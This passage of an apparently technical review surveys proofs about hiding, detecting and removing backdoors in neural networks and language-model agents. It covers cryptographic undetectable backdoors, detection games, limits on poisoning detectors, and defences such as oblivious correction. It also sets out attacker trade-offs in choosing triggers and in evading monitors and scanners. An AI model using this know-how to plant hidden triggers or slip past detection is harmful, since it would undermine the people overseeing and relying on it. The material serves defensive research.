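A backdoor's key may also give its owner less power than it seems to. Even classifiers without backdoors have adversarial examples. According to lecture notes from MIT, if an input consists of n independent bits, almost every input is within roughly √n bit changes of one that the classifier gets wrong, or about 100 changes for 10,000 bits. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues argue that their triggers need far smaller changes than that. But Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that in the lattice-based version, someone without the key can efficiently do better than the key's owner, so the key, though well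 hidden, gives its owner no real advantage.

### What the proofs leave open for agents

Neither result shows that an ordinarily trained transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can hide a backdoor from a defender who has its weights. The white-box proof needs the random layer to stay unchanged, but ordinary training changes every layer. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive gradient descent. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes the focus on relatively simple models as a trade-off for mathematical rigour.

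The black-box result carries over more easily, because it doesn't depend on how the original model works. Someone could in principle build a signature check into an agent's model, and no amount of testing would set it off. But a signature looks like a string of random characters, and the attacker has to get it to the agent, for example by putting it on a web page.

Cryptography can't protect a trigger such as a date or a company name, because a tester could find it by trying likely dates and names, even if the attacker hid the rule perfectly inside the weights. An attacker therefore has to choose between a trigger that turns up by itself and one that cryptography can protect. A long, unusual text that the attacker knows the victim will open might offer some of both, but most of the triggers researchers have planted in agents are short and guessable.

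### Hidden even from unlimited computing power

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger kind of undetectability for deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m numbers, where m is smaller than n. The later layers must not stretch or shrink the differences between their inputs too much, and the network's inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range.

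The backdoor is a secret change that its owner can make to any input with almost no effect on the output. In the researchers' demonstration, an altered picture of an ankle boot was much closer to the original, in the network's internal representation, than a different picture of an ankle boot was. Such a backdoor could help someone evade a filter, but it wouldn't force an agent to issue a chosen command.

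Total variation distance measures how well the backdoor is hidden. It is the largest possible gap between the chance that a test flags a backdoored model and the chance that it flags a clean one. For these networks, the distance is at most about √(m/n), leaving out constants and logarithms. If the first layer compresses n = 1,000,000 numbers into m = 100, that is 1%. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of clean models could then catch only about 6% of backdoored ones, however much computing power it had.

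This part of the proof doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. The proof uses the lattice assumption only to show that nobody without the key can efficiently find an equally powerful change.

With unlimited time, though, anyone could find such a change in an honestly trained network too. The two kinds of network are nearly the same, except that somebody knows the backdoored one's secret. This is an extreme case of the problem with defining a backdoor by whether someone put it there. A defender can't find evidence of sabotage in the weights if the same weights could just as well have come from honest training.

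Other researchers have extended the 2022 work to a class of language models. They use indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles any two programs with the same behaviour so that nobody can efficiently tell the results apart. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this approach far from practical. It also requires even the honest models to contain scrambled circuits, which ordinary open-weight models have no reason to contain. Two more constructions from 2026 target practical image classifiers, but their undetectability is either only computational or supported by experiments rather than proof.

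### Judging one input at a time

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies an easier problem, in which the defender receives a model and one input and has to decide whether that input is a trigger. A monitor does something similar while an agent is running. Scanning before deployment is harder because the defender isn't given an input to check.

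They describe the problem as a game. The attacker first chooses what ordinary inputs look like and picks an honest function, f, that labels each input 0 or 1. The trigger, x*, is then drawn at random from the ordinary inputs. Next, the attacker picks a backdoored function, f*, from the same class of functions. It must mislabel x* and can disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. Finally, a coin toss decides whether the defender gets f with a random input or f* with the trigger. The defender can read the function's full description and has to say which pair it is.

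The random draw matters because an attacker could otherwise choose a trigger x* where the honest function has a strange exception and the "backdoored" function does not. No defender could tell this case from one where the backdoored function has the exception.

For a defender with unlimited computing power, the answer depends on a quantity from learning theory called the VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs that the functions in a class can label in every possible combination. The class of rules "answer 1 if the number is above some threshold" has a VC dimension of 1. Such a rule can give a single number either label, but it can't label the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0. The defender's best possible chance of winning is

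max(½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε))

where Θ stands for "up to a constant factor". The defender wins almost every time if the backdoor affects a much smaller share of inputs than 1/VC.

Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million. The defender labels about 200,000 ordinary inputs with the suspect function and learns a new function from them. The chance that the backdoor affects any of these inputs is less than 20%. If it affects none, the new function has at most a 0.5% chance of mislabelling the input being checked. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and rejects the input if the vote disagrees with the suspect function's label. This method wins the game at least 98.5% of the time.

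The approach is close to the distillation test from TrojAI, which also relies on a student model rarely seeing the trigger. It is less reassuring for large networks, because their VC dimension typically grows at least as fast as the number of weights. For the approach to work on a model with 7 billion parameters, the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one input in 7 billion.

### What an efficient defender can't do

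The best learning method in that proof can take exponential time. If a class of functions has an efficient learning algorithm, the defender can use that instead, so Christiano and colleagues conclude that efficient learning makes efficient defence possible. The reverse isn't always true, because they also construct a class that a defender can protect efficiently but nobody can learn efficiently.

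A defender can protect a decision tree without using learning. Each input follows a series of questions to a leaf, which holds the label. If the inputs are random strings of bits, half of them take each branch, so a leaf 30 questions deep receives about one input in a billion. A backdoor that changes the labels of very few inputs has to involve a deep leaf in either the original tree or the altered one. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, an ordinary input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of going 30 questions deep. The defender can therefore run the tree once and reject the input if it goes too deep.

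For more general programs, efficient defence can fail completely. Christiano and colleagues consider Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which can represent any program that runs in a reasonable time on inputs of a given length. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, an attacker can change a circuit's answer on one input so that no efficient defender can detect the change noticeably better than by tossing a coin, even when given both the circuit and the trigger. A defender with unlimited computing power would nearly always succeed.

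In a smaller example from the paper, Thomas Read backdoored a simple logical formula so that it gives the wrong answer on just one input. On random inputs, each step of the altered formula still receives every combination of values at least an eighth of the time. Someone looking for unusual internal activity, such as a step in a rare state, would therefore see nothing odd when the trigger arrived. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the part that almost never activates, but nobody knows how to do this in general for a large neural network.

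Ordinary training probably wouldn't produce anything like the scrambled circuits in the proof, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, although trained networks can be hard to read for other reasons. They also point out that a defender who knew how the attacker's function was built could easily recognise the trigger. That is a reason to ask a publisher for training records as well as weights. A bigger difference between the game and real attacks on agents is that the game's trigger is random. An attacker who picks a victim's host name as the trigger isn't drawing it at random from ordinary inputs, so the defender's guarantees don't apply directly.

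### No detector works against every attack

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, asked whether one detector could tell if training data had been poisoned, for every kind of clean data and every attack. They reached a negative result without using cryptography. In their setting, the attacker replaces some of the training examples, and the detector must use the trained model and some clean examples to decide whether anyone poisoned the data.

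If the number of possible examples is infinite, then for any detector there is some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than chance. This is true even if the detector sees the entire training set and knows exactly how likely every clean example is.

If the number of possible examples is finite, a universal detector needs a training set of at least a certain size. For an error rate of 10%, with an overlap of up to 0.1% between the clean and poisoned distributions, the minimum is roughly

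N ≈ √(0.001 · K · ln 5)

where K is the number of possible examples. Pichler and colleagues calculate a minimum of about 10 examples for Iris, a tiny table of flower measurements, a billion for a table of census records, and 10³⁶⁹⁷ for CIFAR-10. For texts of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, the same formula gives about 10²⁵⁴.

The formula resembles the one for the birthday problem, in which a group must reach a certain size before two people are likely to share a birthday. An attacker could draw the poisoned examples from a secret subset of normal ones, and the detector would have no evidence of poisoning until some repeated.

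This also suggests why the result is less alarming than it sounds. A universal detector has to catch even poison made of normal examples, which might teach the model nothing harmful. A company checking whether an agent will upload its credentials can ignore such cases. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can work in specific situations, and conclude that a detector needs assumptions about the attacker or the data. Scanners for language models already make such assumptions, for example that the payload is predictable or that the model has memorised the trigger. The researchers also complain that nearly all published defences are evaluated only on backdoored models, with no false positive rate for clean ones.

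### Distance as a limit on both sides

Another inequality in the same paper helps to explain what makes a backdoor detectable. Suppose the detector has the training data and knows both the clean distribution, P₀, and the poisoned one, P_b. Its error rate, when half the datasets are poisoned, is still at least

½ − ½ · k · TV(P₀, P_b)

where k is the expected number of poisoned examples and TV is the total variation distance. With ten poisoned examples and a distance of 1%, even the best detector is wrong at least 45% of the time.

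But an attack that subtle can't accomplish much. If two sets of training data are hard to tell apart, the models trained on them must be too. In this example, poisoning could raise the chance that training produces a backdoored model by at most ten percentage points. If an attack instead produces a working backdoor in 99% of training runs and honest training never does, the clean and poisoned datasets must differ enough that a fully informed detector would be wrong at most 0.5% of the time.

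Real defenders don't know the poisoned distribution and often don't have the training data. The calculation still shows that a reliable poisoning attack has to leave a trace in the data, whether or not it also leaves one in the weights. Cryptographic constructions that tamper with random numbers avoid this limit because they don't change the data.

### A guarantee for one kind of edit

The strongest guarantee for an agent is the minimum size that Zeng and colleagues proved for their edited neurons when each handles one payload token. A short calculation shows why there has to be a minimum. If |g|, |u| and |d| are the lengths of a neuron's gate, up and down weights, and |h| is the length of the incoming activations, the neuron's effect on the output can't be larger than

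|g| · |u| · |d| · |h|²

Suppose |h|² is 4,000 and the neuron needs an effect of 2,000 to force its token. The product |g| · |u| · |d| must then be at least 0.5, however the attacker divides it among the three lists. If the product is well below 0.5 for ordinary neurons in that layer, a defender can find the edited one without knowing the trigger.

An attacker who spread the trigger's effect evenly over ten neurons would need a product of only 0.05 for each, which might not stand out. The guarantee also requires ordinary neurons to stay below the minimum, and only measurements on clean models can establish that.

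### Removing what nobody can find

A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers for some inputs, scattered at random. To compute 7 + 5, a user could pick a random number, say 60, and run the program on 7 + 60 and 5 − 60. The answers should be 67 and 45, which the program should then add to get 12. The user never runs the program on 7 + 5 directly, so an error there doesn't affect the result. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes a mistake very unlikely.

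Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues apply this to models whose correct answers follow a known kind of pattern. If the pattern is linear, the defender can run the model on two other inputs that lie on a straight line with the suspicious one, and work out the answer from those. For example, if a model prices 20 square metres of flooring at 60 euros and 35 at 105, then 50 should cost 150, regardless of the model's output for 50. The method chooses the two points so that each looks like a random ordinary input, on which the model is probably right. It then repeats this and takes the median of the results.

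This needs only the model's answers, and the number of questions doesn't grow with the number of input variables, but small errors grow roughly in proportion to the number of variables. The researchers have a similar method for polynomials. For another class of functions, which includes shallow decision trees, they can build a new model free of the old one's backdoors.

The proofs assume nothing about how the attacker built the backdoor, but they require the model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a few labelled examples. They also require the correct answers to follow the assumed pattern, which is harder to check. Another proof shows that no method of this kind can work for every distribution of data.

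A simpler defence in the 2022 paper averages the model's answers over random small changes to the input. This works if the trigger is a much smaller change than the added noise, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that an attacker with a particular input in mind can also corrupt the answers for everything near it, so that averaging still gives the wrong answer.

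Nobody has a comparable rule for tool calls. The right command for one repository doesn't follow from the right commands for two others the way a price follows from two other prices. A loose equivalent would be to ask an agent for its next action several times, replacing details such as the host name at random, and to distrust any command that appears only with the original details. This might catch some backdoors, but a command may legitimately depend on those details, and no theorem establishes how often the comparison would be right. Reese and colleagues still describe complete removal as unsolved, since a defender can't be certain that nothing remains.

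A buyer could instead ask for proof that the training was honest. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues discuss cryptographic methods that let a company prove it ran an agreed procedure on agreed data. The buyer would also have to supply or verify the random numbers used in training, because their white-box backdoor is planted by tampering only with those numbers. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. The approach is also better suited to companies that only rent out computing power than to those that design the training, as most publishers of language models do.

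The table sets out what each result assumes and how far it applies to agents.

| Result | Defender's access | Main assumption | Models covered | Bearing on agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature backdoor, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues | Answers only | One-way functions exist | Any classifier | Testing can't find an unguessable trigger, but the weights may reveal the check |
| Random-feature backdoor, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues | Weights and training data | Certain lattice or pattern-finding problems are hard | One hidden layer of fixed random weights | Weight analysis can fail in principle, with no proof for trained transformers |
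| Statistically hidden backdoor, Bogdanov and colleagues | Weights and unlimited computing power | None for hiding it; hard lattice problems for its power | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Little direct bearing, since it can't force a chosen command |
| Defence by learning, Christiano and colleagues | Full description and one input to judge | Random trigger that affects very few inputs | Classes with a small enough VC dimension | Concerns monitoring during use, not scanning in advance |
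| Limit on efficient defence, Christiano and colleagues | Full description and one input to judge | One-way functions and obfuscation exist | Boolean circuits of polynomial size | A monitor could fail on a deliberately scrambled model |
| No universal detector, Pichler and colleagues | Model and clean data, or even the training data | The detector must handle every attack | Any model trained on poisoned data | A detector has to assume something about the attack |
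| Minimum size of an edit, Zeng and colleagues | Weights | One strong, distinct neuron per payload token | Networks with an edited last feed-forward layer | Applies directly, but only to this kind of edit |
| Removal without detection, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues | Answers, sometimes with labelled data | Correct answers follow a known pattern | Any sufficiently accurate model for such a task | No known version for tool calls |
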